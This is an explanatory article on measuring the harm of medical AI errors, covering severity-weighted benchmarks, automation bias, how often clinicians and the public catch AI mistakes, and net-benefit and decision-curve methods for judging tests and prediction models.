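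The 37% rate for doing nothing also depends on the strict rule that an action counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. In the other 63% of cases, the physicians did not unanimously call any action critical.

Wu and colleagues report that the physicians' ratings agreed for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. But ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as agreeing with one another, even though they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm. The figure is therefore evidence that specialists largely agree on what a doctor should do, but much weaker evidence that they agree on how harmful it would be not to do it. Requiring a unanimous vote for "severe" is a sensible precaution, though it probably leaves out some critical actions.

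### From potential harm to actual harm

"Potential for harm" assumes that the doctor does everything the advice recommends and nothing else. But in the paper's randomised study, physicians with an AI assistant often left out its good suggestions, and they presumably ignore some bad ones too.

Even a doctor who followed the advice exactly would not injure a patient every time. Leaving out a critical blood test does harm only if the test would have found something. The medication studies suggest that the gap between potential and actual harm could be large. In the 1995 hospital study, five of the 40 errors that could have injured a patient did. In England, there are about 2,800 potentially severe medication errors for each death that errors cause or contribute to. A hospital that bought the best system on NOHARM and therefore expected 2.9% of its consultations to end in severe harm would almost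 certainly be far too pessimistic.

The benchmark's severity weights don't help with the conversion either. For their overall score, Wu and colleagues weight mild, moderate and severe errors 1:8:24. They tried many combinations and chose this one because small changes to the weights barely altered the ranking of models. That is a reasonable choice for a leaderboard, but it doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one, so someone calculating expected harm would have to choose new weights.

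### When severity changes the ranking

*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* tests whether voice systems act on what they hear as well as on a caller's words. Its severity-weighted risk score multiplies two weights. The first depends on what is at stake: 10 for life and safety, 5 for financial loss or fraud, 4 for a duty to a vulnerable customer, 2 for privacy or compliance, and 1 for poor service. The second depends on the mistake. Carrying out a routine request when the sound calls for protective action has a weight of 1, most failures to act have 0.5, an unnecessary protective step has 0.2, and a clarifying question has 0.1. Across 32 systems, the rankings by accuracy and by risk had a correlation of only 0.48.

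On a silent emergency call with a man shouting threats in the background, a system that runs the routine check for a text telephone scores 10 × 1 = 10, while one that asks a clarifying question scores 10 × 0.1 = 1. The published risk score averages these products and rescales the average so that 100 would mean a life-threatening mistake on every call.

| System | Credit for correct actions | Risk score |
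|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.57 | 9.6 |
| Inkling | 0.47 | 8.2 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni | 0.16 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 0.33 | 18.1 |

Gemini earns the most credit of the 28 voice systems on calls where the sound matters, but three systems have lower risk scores. One of them is Nemotron, which mostly asks clarifying questions. Qwen3-Omni-30B earns twice as much credit as Nemotron, but its risk score is also twice as high because it carries out the routine request on 70% of the calls that need protection.

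In the paper's sensitivity analysis, changing the weights for the stakes from 10, 5, 4, 2 and 1 to 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 left the ranking of systems unchanged. Raising the weight of a clarifying question from 0.1 to 0.5 reordered the middle of the ranking. The low correlation therefore depends mostly on how harmful we judge hesitation to be, and hardly at all on the stakes. A weight of 0.1 seems low when the caller is struggling to breathe.

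Weighting mistakes by their stakes can change a ranking only if systems differ in where they make their mistakes. If every system made the same proportion of its mistakes on life-and-death calls, the weights would multiply all their scores by the same number and not change their order. The voice systems' mistakes were apparently distributed similarly enough that the weights didn't change their ranking. In the invented exam example, Systems A and B made mistakes on entirely different cases, so their ranking depended on the weights.

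## How often people catch the errors

An error does no harm if someone corrects it in time. The share of a system's answers that are wrong and still take effect is:

Errors that get through = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a system gets 10% of its answers wrong and staff catch 80% of the errors, so 2.0% of its answers are uncaught errors (10% × 0.2). A newer system gets only 2% wrong, but staff catch just 20% of the errors, so 1.6% of its answers are uncaught errors (2% × 0.8). The newer system makes 80% fewer errors, but harm falls by only 20%, assuming that an uncaught error is as harmful as before. An estimate that assumed staff would still catch 80% of errors would be 0.4%, a quarter of the true figure.

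The newer system in this example can't do more harm than the old one, because even if staff caught nothing, only 2.0% would get through. A smaller improvement in accuracy could increase harm. If the error rate fell from 10% to 5% and the catch rate fell from 80% to 50%, the rate of uncaught errors would rise from 2.0% to 2.5%.

### Why the catch rate falls as accuracy rises

Automation bias is the tendency to adopt a machine's advice without checking it independently. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies of it in aviation, medicine and the military in 2010. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that they explained it by how people divide their attention. Someone with several things to do will spend less time checking a tool that is usually right, which is often sensible. A doctor who finds a mistake in one answer in ten has good reason to read them all closely. If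 only one in fifty is wrong, the doctor finds far fewer mistakes for the same effort and may stop expecting them.

The catch rate can also fall even when staff are as careful as before. Suppose the 10% system makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, 80 of them glaring and 20 plausible. Staff catch every glaring error and no plausible ones. If the newer system makes 4 glaring errors and 16 plausible ones, the catch rate drops from 80% to 20%. Developers could easily produce this pattern without meaning to, since glaring errors are the easiest to find and fix.

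People are especially likely to miss a plausible error if they would have made it themselves. A doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous in pregnancy can't correct an AI system that recommends it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often than experts do, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check.

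### Trials with planted errors

Researchers can measure how people respond to bad advice by planting errors in it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of this kind, run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the cases.

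Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages include the three cases in which neither group's advice was altered. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group's leading diagnosis was right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors.

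The 62% includes physicians who got the right answer without ever seeing the error, so it isn't the catch rate. Consulting the AI was optional, and only about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial also had no group without AI, so some of the gap between 90.5% and 62% may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice.

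*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the effect was larger. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

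A hospital probably wouldn't buy a tool that was wrong 30% of the time. Errors that frequent might have made the radiologists suspicious, in which case they would catch an even smaller share of a better tool's errors. But they also knew that no patient depended on their answers, so they might take more care at work.

Explanations don't reliably help. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and showing them a visual explanation of each recommendation did not remove the effect. Warnings may work better. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which 175 students classified tissue samples for an invented disease, and those warned that the AI made errors adopted less of its bias. That result may not apply to doctors on a ward, and the physicians in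 Pakistan had 20 hours of training that included much the same warning.

### When the errors are the system's own

A planted error may be easier or harder to spot than one a system really makes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used the system's own errors. They built CORA, which answers dermatology questions and cites its sources, and tested it with 46 physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then again after seeing CORA's answer and judging whether its citations supported it. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

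The counts in the paper make it possible to sort all 736 decisions:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Chanda and colleagues report that physicians resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48 decisions (64.6%). That rate excludes the 44 decisions in which the physician had also started with a wrong answer. None of those ended with a correct answer, so physicians caught 31 of CORA's 92 errors. The formula should use this 34% rate.

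CORA was wrong on 20% of the questions that physicians first got wrong, but on only 9% of those they got right. If their errors had been unrelated, CORA and the physicians would both have been wrong about 27 times instead of 44. Multiplying CORA's error rate by the physicians' error rate would therefore make the pair look safer than it was.

An estimate of the harm CORA adds should treat those 44 decisions differently, because the physicians would have been wrong without it. With the tool, 110 answers that were wrong when physicians worked alone became right, and 23 right answers became wrong, 17 of them after wrong advice.

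When physicians thought a citation supported CORA's wrong answer, they abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. Chanda and colleagues see this as a safety risk of citing sources. It probably is one, but the physicians judged the support themselves, and someone who already finds an answer convincing may read its citation generously. An experiment that randomly added or removed citations would show how much of the difference the citations cause.

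Physicians in this study also had to commit to an answer before seeing CORA's. A doctor in a hurry may read the AI's answer first and then have no answer of their own to defend.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) has a more encouraging result. In its randomised crossover trial, pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without an AI system. The system's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%), and pathologists adopted a wrong prediction to the patient's detriment in 12 of them. Those 12 include only cases in which accuracy fell, not those that the pathologist would have got wrong anyway, so the catch rate isn't necessarily 90%. These errors were far rarer than the ones in the mammogram experiment, yet they seem to have misled people much less often, so rarity alone evidently doesn't determine how often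 people catch errors. It may matter more that pathologists can check the prediction against the slide.

### How often people catch human errors

In their 1995 study of injuries from drugs, Bates and colleagues found that hospital staff intercepted 48% of the dangerous errors made when a doctor ordered a drug, but none of those made when a nurse gave it. A doctor's order passes through a pharmacist and a nurse before the drug reaches the patient, but no one comes after the nurse to catch a mistake. The 48% may be somewhat high because the study could not count errors that no one noticed.

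The clinicians in the Kenyan study rejected 41% of harmful AI recommendations, which is close to 48%. The similar rates don't show that doctors check AI about as well as pharmacists check doctors, because the two kinds of checking differ. A pharmacist has different training from the prescriber, has a separate record of the patient's drugs and is responsible for looking for errors. A doctor who consults an AI system is checking advice they asked for, often because they were unsure. If an AI tool drafts prescriptions for a doctor to sign, a pharmacist would still check them. If it advises patients at home, then, as with the nurse, no other professional would check its work.

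### Good advice that people discard

Someone who ignored all of an AI system's advice would catch every error but get no benefit. A catch rate is therefore incomplete without the share of good advice that people reject. In the dermatology study, physicians who had started with a wrong answer rejected CORA's right one in 61 of 171 cases. CORA alone was right on 87.5% of these questions, so the physicians' final answers were less accurate than those of the tool they were supervising.

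*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning in a trial of 50 physicians, though GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, AI help did improve physicians' diagnoses, whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own, but physicians with AI still did not clearly beat the AI alone. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Liu and colleagues examined 52 studies of clinicians working with AI and found that the teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

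One cause is algorithm aversion, in which people override advice even after hearing that it is more accurate than they are. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that about three-quarters of studies on the subject find it and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. The same doctor may also show automation bias, distrusting the system when confident but deferring to it when unsure. People are also bad at telling which is happening. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, AI use made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, but they could not reliably tell helpful influence from harmful influence.

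Wu and colleagues studied the problem with cases from NOHARM, their benchmark of AI medical advice. They recruited 101 US physicians in general specialties, such as family and emergency medicine. Each physician wrote management plans for six cases, two under each of three conditions:

- **Conventional resources:** internet searches and reference works, but no AI
- **AI-assisted:** a chat window with GPT-5.4
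- **Any resource:** whatever the physician liked, including commercial medical AI

This gave 606 plans, 202 per condition. The order of the conditions varied between physicians so that practice or fatigue would not favour any one condition. Plans scored higher when they covered the needed actions and avoided inappropriate ones, and severe mistakes counted more.

Plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. The gap was wider between physicians who used AI and those who didn't, but that comparison wasn't randomised, and physicians who chose to use AI may differ in other ways. The gains were modest, and physicians with AI still scored below many systems working alone.

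The chat transcripts suggest that this was because physicians often left out of their plans appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had raised. Conversations were short, averaging 1.8 physician messages per case, but physicians who wrote more messages did no better. If physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' actual plans or GPT-5.4's recommendations in those chats, evidently because the two missed different things.

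Busy physicians may arrange counselling or follow-up without writing it in the plan, which may explain some of the shortfall. The analysis also doesn't provide a catch rate, because it covers good suggestions that physicians left out, not bad ones that they rejected.

### Members of the public

Patients who consult a chatbot at home have to catch its errors themselves. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the Oxford trial of 1,298 people, in which language models did much better alone than with users. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Participants in the UK then worked through up to two scenarios each, using GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command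 R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search.

On their own, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with participants, they did so between 66% and 73% of the time, depending on the model, and fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. So what people told the model caused the first drop, and what they did with its replies caused a larger one. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the opening message left out information the model needed. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

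Participants were not good at picking out the models' correct suggestions. On average, the models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. If everything on participants' lists came from the models, they dropped about 44% of the wrong suggestions and 31% of the correct ones, which is only a little better than dropping suggestions at random.

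People who used the chatbots were no better at choosing what to do than a control group using internet search, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are well out of date. Nobody appears to have repeated it with newer ones. *SymptomAI* (2026) addresses part of the problem on a larger scale. It randomly assigned 13,917 people, through the Fitbit app, to five styles of AI symptom interview, and in some of these the model asked follow-up questions. Such questions could recover information that people forget to volunteer. But its clinicians assessed the AI's list of possible diagnoses, not what users concluded from it, and the larger loss in Bean and colleagues' trial came at that later stage.

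### Measuring a catch rate before release

A developer can count the errors that people catch, but missed errors go unrecorded, so someone has to examine the system's outputs independently to find them.

A supervised pilot is one way to collect both kinds. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a physician watched every conversation between patients and Google's AMIE system live by video and corrected any errors with the patient afterwards. Suppose such a supervisor flags 40 errors. A second expert reads the same transcripts without seeing the flags and finds 30 errors, including 24 that the supervisor flagged. The supervisor's estimated catch rate is 24/30 = 80%, which implies about 40/0.8 = 50 errors in total.

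This estimate assumes that the errors the second expert finds are no easier for the supervisor to spot than the ones the expert misses. If there are 50 more errors so plausible that neither the expert nor the supervisor notices them, the true catch rate is 40%. Checking the patients' later outcomes would reveal some of these errors. A supervisor whose only task is to watch will catch more than a clinician with a full waiting room, so the test should use the people, workload and screens of the planned deployment.

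The catch rate is also hard to measure precisely. If people catch 80 of 100 errors, the 95% margin is about 8 points either way, so between 12% and 28% of errors get through. From this uncertainty alone, a harm estimate that uses the measured 20% could be about 1.7 times the true harm, or the true harm could be 1.4 times the estimate. For a system that is wrong 2% of the time, collecting 100 natural errors takes 5,000 cases. Planting extra errors is quicker, but people who meet errors more often may watch for them more closely. A tester could check for this by planting errors at different rates in two randomly chosen groups and comparing the catch rates. None of the trials above did this, so the fall from 80% to 20% in the opening example remains an illustration.

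Replacing the people with language models doesn't work well either. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with a model playing the patient. The simulated patients named relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. Exam questions on the same conditions predicted people's performance no better. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20%.

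### Reviewing the riskiest outputs

When people can't check every output, they can check the ones most likely to be wrong. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) tested this on translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. Three language models translated 15,493 passages, and a panel of stronger models scored the translations for risk without seeing a human translation. In a sample of 3,000, the 10% rated riskiest contained 81.6% of the major errors.

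Suppose that a risk score works as well for a system that makes 200 major errors in 10,000 outputs, and that a reviewer corrects 80% of the errors they read:

| Outputs reviewed | Errors among them | Errors corrected | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 1,000 | 20 | 16 | 184 |
| The riskiest 1,000 | 163 | 131 | 69 |
| All 10,000 | 200 | 160 | 40 |

If reviewers catch the same share of errors either way, reading only the riskiest tenth of outputs corrects about four-fifths as many errors as reading everything. It could even correct more than reading everything, because about one in six of the selected outputs contains an error, compared with one in 50 overall, which gives reviewers more reason to stay alert. If reviewers who read everything caught only 20% of the errors, they would correct 40, far fewer than the 131 corrected by reading the riskiest tenth.

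The score should be the probability of an error multiplied by the harm it would do, so that reviewers check an output with a 5% chance of a fatal error before one with a 50% chance of a spelling mistake.

One limitation of Metzger's 81.6% is that language models also decided which translations in that sample contained major errors, with a human translation to help them. When Metzger checked 500 items by hand, the risk score was still the best of the five signals tested. It worked clearly less well when the scoring models were no stronger than the translators.

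The developer of the most capable model has no stronger model to check it with, but a different model of similar strength can partly substitute. In Wu and colleagues' tests of medical advice, having one company's model review another's scored 2.6 percentage points higher than having a model review itself, probably because different models make somewhat different mistakes. The errors the reviewing model misses are likely to be the plausible ones, which a person would also find hardest to catch.

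## Treatment thresholds and net benefit

Medicine has long dealt with errors that aren't equally harmful by judging a test on the decisions it changes. If a patient will get antibiotics whatever the result, even a perfectly accurate test is worthless for that patient. If the result can change the treatment, the test's value depends on how much the treatment helps sick people and how much it hurts healthy ones.

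### The treatment threshold

Suppose a patient has a disease with probability q, and the doctor must decide whether to treat. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out when treatment is the better bet, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. The benefit B is how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without it. The harm H is how much worse off a healthy patient is with treatment than without it. Treating is better on average when

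q × B > (1 − q) × H

The two sides are equal when q = H/(H + B). This value is the threshold probability, p, and the doctor should treat anyone whose probability of disease is higher. If treatment helps a sick patient nine times as much as it hurts a healthy one, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 10%. If the benefit and harm are equal, the threshold is 50%.

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a serious side effect in 1% of people. If the side effect is as bad as a heart attack, the drug is worth taking when a person's heart attack risk is above 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth instead, the threshold would be 5%.

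In that example, the 10% is the probability of a future heart attack, not of having a disease now. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against confusing the two. If a heart condition leads to a heart attack in half the people who have it, the first drug's threshold is a 20% probability of having the condition. They suggest that this confusion partly explains why calculated thresholds often look implausible to practising doctors.

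In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of testing before deciding. If a harmless test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 8 and a negative result by about 0.22. With a treatment threshold of 10%, a patient whose probability of disease starts below 1.4% will still be under the threshold after a positive result, and one who starts above 33% will still be over it after a negative result. The test is useful only for patients in between, and that range is narrower if the test carries risks.

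### Net benefit

The same reasoning can score a test over a whole group of patients. Compared with treating no one, each true positive (TP) gains B and each false positive (FP) costs H. For n patients, the average gain is (TP × B − FP × H)/n. Dividing by B expresses it in units of one sick patient treated, and at the threshold H/B equals p/(1 − p), so

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Vickers and Elkin introduced this measure in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They reasoned that the probability of disease at which a patient would accept treatment shows how that patient weighs a false alarm against a missed disease. The tester therefore needs only the test results and a threshold, not a separate value for every outcome.

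Two tests are each given to 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. Test A is the one described above. Test B has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 98%.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients found | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 90 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
| Accuracy | 89.0% | 94.2% |
| Net benefit, 10% threshold | 0.080 − 0.090 × 1/9 = 0.070 | 0.060 − 0.018 × 1/9 = 0.058 |
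| Net benefit, 50% threshold | 0.080 − 0.090 × 1 = −0.010 | 0.060 − 0.018 × 1 = 0.042 |

For every 1,000 patients, B misses 20 more sick patients than A but raises 72 fewer false alarms. At a 10% threshold, nine false alarms are as bad as one miss, so avoiding 72 false alarms offsets 8 of the 20 extra misses, and A is better by the equivalent of 12 misses. At a 50% threshold, a false alarm is as bad as a miss, so B is much better, and A is worse than not testing anyone.

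B always scores higher on accuracy because accuracy counts every error equally, which is the same as assuming a 50% threshold. That threshold might suit a decision about risky surgery, but it would be strange for a cheap blood test that follows up a possible cancer.

Net benefit equals the base rate minus the expected harm per patient if a missed disease has a severity weight of 1 and a false alarm has a weight of p/(1 − p). At the 10% threshold, A's expected harm is 0.020 from misses plus 0.010 from false alarms, or 0.030 in total, so its net benefit is 0.100 − 0.030 = 0.070. The test with the highest net benefit therefore has the lowest expected harm, provided that misses and false alarms are the only harms and everyone acts on the result.

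In *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (Washton and Toma, 2026), the most accurate of three classifiers for opioid misuse was right 86.7% of the time but missed 61.5% of the people who had misused opioids. Only 11.7% of the sample had misused opioids, so flagging nobody would have been 88.3% accurate. But in 1,000 people, the classifier would find about 45 cases and raise about 61 false alarms. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, as the researchers assumed when training the classifier, its net benefit is about 0.025, compared with zero for flagging nobody.

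### Decision curves

A decision curve plots net benefit across a plausible range of thresholds. It normally includes two reference strategies, treating everyone and treating no one. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero. Treating everyone includes every sick patient but also every healthy one, so its net benefit is high at low thresholds and falls steeply as the threshold rises.

For the two tests above, the best strategy changes three times:

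| Threshold probability | Best strategy |
|---|---|
| Below 2.4% | Treat everyone |
| 2.4% to 22% | Use test A |
| 22% to 77% | Use test B |
| Above 77% | Treat no one |

*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows how to find some of these limits without drawing a graph. A test is better than treating no one if the share of flagged patients who are sick (its positive predictive value) is above the threshold. It is better than treating everyone if the share of unflagged patients who are sick is below the threshold. With test A, 80 of 170 flagged patients are sick (47%), as are 20 of 830 unflagged patients (2.4%). Test A is therefore better than treating everyone or treating no one at any threshold between 2.4% and 47%, though test B is better than A in the upper part of that range.

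Vickers and colleagues use biopsies for prostate cancer as their main example. In their hypothetical study, 10% of men with a raised blood marker have high-grade cancer, and the usual practice is to biopsy them all. A doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one such cancer has a threshold of 10%. At that threshold, using a prediction model does as much good as avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any cancers. Biopsying everyone is better only at thresholds below 2% or 3%. Vickers and colleagues stop their graph at 20% because they think it would be unreasonable to demand a higher risk before accepting a biopsy.

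Net benefit depends on the base rate, so a tester has to use the base rate of the planned setting. *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification* reports a decision curve from a sample in which 33.8% of patients had sepsis. It warns that the curve overstates the benefit in emergency departments, where 5% to 15% of patients have sepsis.

Decision curves are still uncommon in some fields. A 2026 review of machine learning in cardiac surgery, *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, found that few studies included one. It concludes that most published models lack evidence that using them would improve decisions.

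### Why probabilities have to be calibrated

A threshold is useful only if the system's probabilities are calibrated. For example, about 20% of the patients it puts at 20% risk should turn out to have the disease.

The area under the curve (AUC), the most common score for prediction models, is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen healthy one. It does not measure net benefit. As Vickers and colleagues point out, dividing every estimate by ten would leave the AUC unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk of aggressive cancer would hear that his risk was 4% and probably decline a biopsy.

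*Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* (Matsumoto, Ishihara and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of this problem in language models. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, both from 2025, the records and brain scans of 175 patients with bleeding in the brain at a Japanese hospital. The models estimated each patient's probability of a poor outcome, meaning death or at least moderate disability at discharge. Of the 175 patients, 79% had a poor outcome.

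GPT-5 had an AUC of 0.85, the same as a conventional model that the team had trained on the hospital's earlier patients. But its probabilities were too low. By the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, GPT-5 did worse than giving every patient the same 79% risk. The net benefits were:

| Strategy | 50% threshold | 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|
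| Treat everyone | 0.59 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5, shown the conventional model's prediction | 0.59 | 0.46 |

At a 50% threshold, a doctor would have done better to treat everyone than to rely on GPT-5. Hoessly describes this pattern in systems that underestimate risk. Such systems leave too many high-risk patients untreated, which does the most damage when the threshold is below the base rate. Overestimating risk does the most damage when the threshold is above the base rate, where it can make relying on the system worse than treating no one.

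Most of GPT-5's shortfall at the 80% threshold seems to come from calibration. Matsumoto and colleagues report that a cut-off of 46% separated the patients best, catching 68% of the poor outcomes and wrongly flagging 8% of the other patients. A doctor with an 80% threshold who acted whenever GPT-5 gave a risk of 46% or more would get a net benefit of about 0.47, nearly three times the 0.16 from acting only when it gave a risk of 80% or more. The higher figure is somewhat optimistic because the cut-off comes from the same 175 patients, and another hospital might need a different one.

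The study ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and newer models may be better calibrated. A bigger problem is that the stated purpose, guiding early management, could mean many things. A doctor might reasonably call a specialist at a 10% risk of a poor outcome but want far more certainty before limiting treatment. Hoessly warns that net benefit is arbitrary unless the threshold reflects the harms and benefits of a specific action.

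Developers can often correct calibration without changing the model, by adjusting its scores to match outcomes in past cases. *Cite What You Explore* (2026) did this for three language models that predict eight diseases from medical records. Before the correction, their Brier scores were worse than those from always predicting the base rate. Afterwards, at every threshold tested, all three had a higher net benefit than referring every patient for review.

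That comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because the thresholds were chosen to fall below, near and above the average base rate rather than to reflect the cost of a review. At thresholds above the base rate, referring everyone is worse than referring no one, so a model is useful only if its net benefit is above zero.

Good calibration isn't enough either. Flores and colleagues give the example of a forecast that assigns everyone the average risk, which is perfectly calibrated but can't help a doctor choose between patients. A system also doesn't have to be calibrated at every level of risk. If the threshold is 10%, confusing a 60% risk with an 80% risk doesn't change the decision. The system only needs to put patients on the same side of 10% as their true risk.

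### Uncertain base rates and costs

A developer who sells a system to many clinics may not know how common the disease will be in each. At a threshold of 25%, test B is better than test A if fewer than about 12% of patients are sick, and A is better above that. A developer who expects 10% would choose B, but without much confidence.

Flores and colleagues propose averaging net benefit over a range of base rates. The user sets the relative weight of the two errors and the lowest and highest plausible base rates. Their formula averages over the range on a log-odds scale, so the span from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 counts about as much as the span from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Over a range of 5% to 20%, the average net benefit is 0.060 for test B and 0.059 for test A. The choice between them hardly matters on average, so the developer might do better to find out each clinic's base rate.

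Flores and colleagues show that, for a calibrated system, the AUC is an average of accuracy over different base rates. But the system's own scores determine which base rates count most, so two systems tested on the same patients can have their accuracy averaged over different ranges of base rates. The AUC also ignores miscalibration. In public intensive-care data, a standard mortality score had a higher AUC for African American patients than for white patients, but it was badly miscalibrated for African Americans and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients. Flores and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small to show whether this holds more widely.

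Their score requires a fixed cost ratio. Another version also allows for uncertain costs, but they describe its formulas as hard to interpret and slow to compute. A simpler option is to repeat the calculation with a few different cost ratios and see whether the choice of system changes.

Computer scientists have a parallel method, cost curves, which plot expected loss instead of benefit. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, compared decision curves with one type, the Brier curve. With FN for missed cases, its loss is

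Loss = 2 × [(1 − p) × FN/n + p × FP/n]

At a 10% threshold, test A's loss is 0.054 and test B's is 0.076, so A is again better. At 50%, the losses are 0.11 for A and 0.058 for B, which are the tests' error rates. Millard and colleagues prove that the same system scores better under both methods at any one threshold.

The methods can lead to different conclusions when someone combines results from several thresholds. Net benefit assigns a value of 1 to finding each sick patient, whatever the threshold. But a young man may have a lower threshold for a prostate biopsy than an old man because finding his cancer would save more years of life. Adding their net benefits would miss that difference. Brier curves instead assume that the harms of a false positive and a false negative have a constant sum, which is no more realistic in general. Millard and colleagues recommend working out the harms of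 each error for the groups in question.

### Whose threshold, and which harms

*Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the ratio of harm to benefit as "typically subjective" and says it varies between clinicians and between patients. Vickers and colleagues therefore plot net benefit across the whole range of reasonable thresholds. If one system is best throughout, nobody has to settle the disagreement. When the curves cross, as they do for tests A and B, someone has to choose for people who would make different choices. A hospital could use both tests and let patients decide, but a company that ships one version of a product can't offer its users that choice.

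Sometimes the threshold depends on doctors' time rather than patients' preferences. In *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, Taseen and Ethier (2021) studied alerts that would prompt doctors in two Quebec hospitals to discuss end-of-life care with patients likely to die within a year. The discussions do little harm but take up doctors' time, so in the main analysis they set the threshold at the level that triggered alerts for 10% of admissions.

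Net benefit also leaves out any harm that is neither a miss nor an unnecessary treatment. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review, notes that the standard formula does not count the burden of obtaining the prediction. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients a doctor would test to find one case if the test were perfect. An answer of 50 means subtracting 1/50, or 0.02, from the net benefit. If test A were an uncomfortable procedure with this burden and test B a questionnaire, A's net benefit at the 10% threshold would fall from 0.070 to 0.050, below B's 0.058.

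That correction works for harms that fall on everyone who takes the test. Harms such as a leak of medical records, or doctors losing the skill of diagnosing without help, are harder to include. The formula also gives all missed cases the same weight, although some of these patients would have recovered anyway and others die. A tester can address this by calculating net benefit separately for mild and severe forms of the disease.

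Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that doctors treat everyone the system flags and no one else. At the 10% threshold, A's advantage over B disappears if doctors follow fewer than 83% of A's alerts but all of B's, assuming they are as likely to ignore a true alert as a false one. Doctors could easily ignore that many of A's alerts, because 53% of them are false, compared with 23% of B's.

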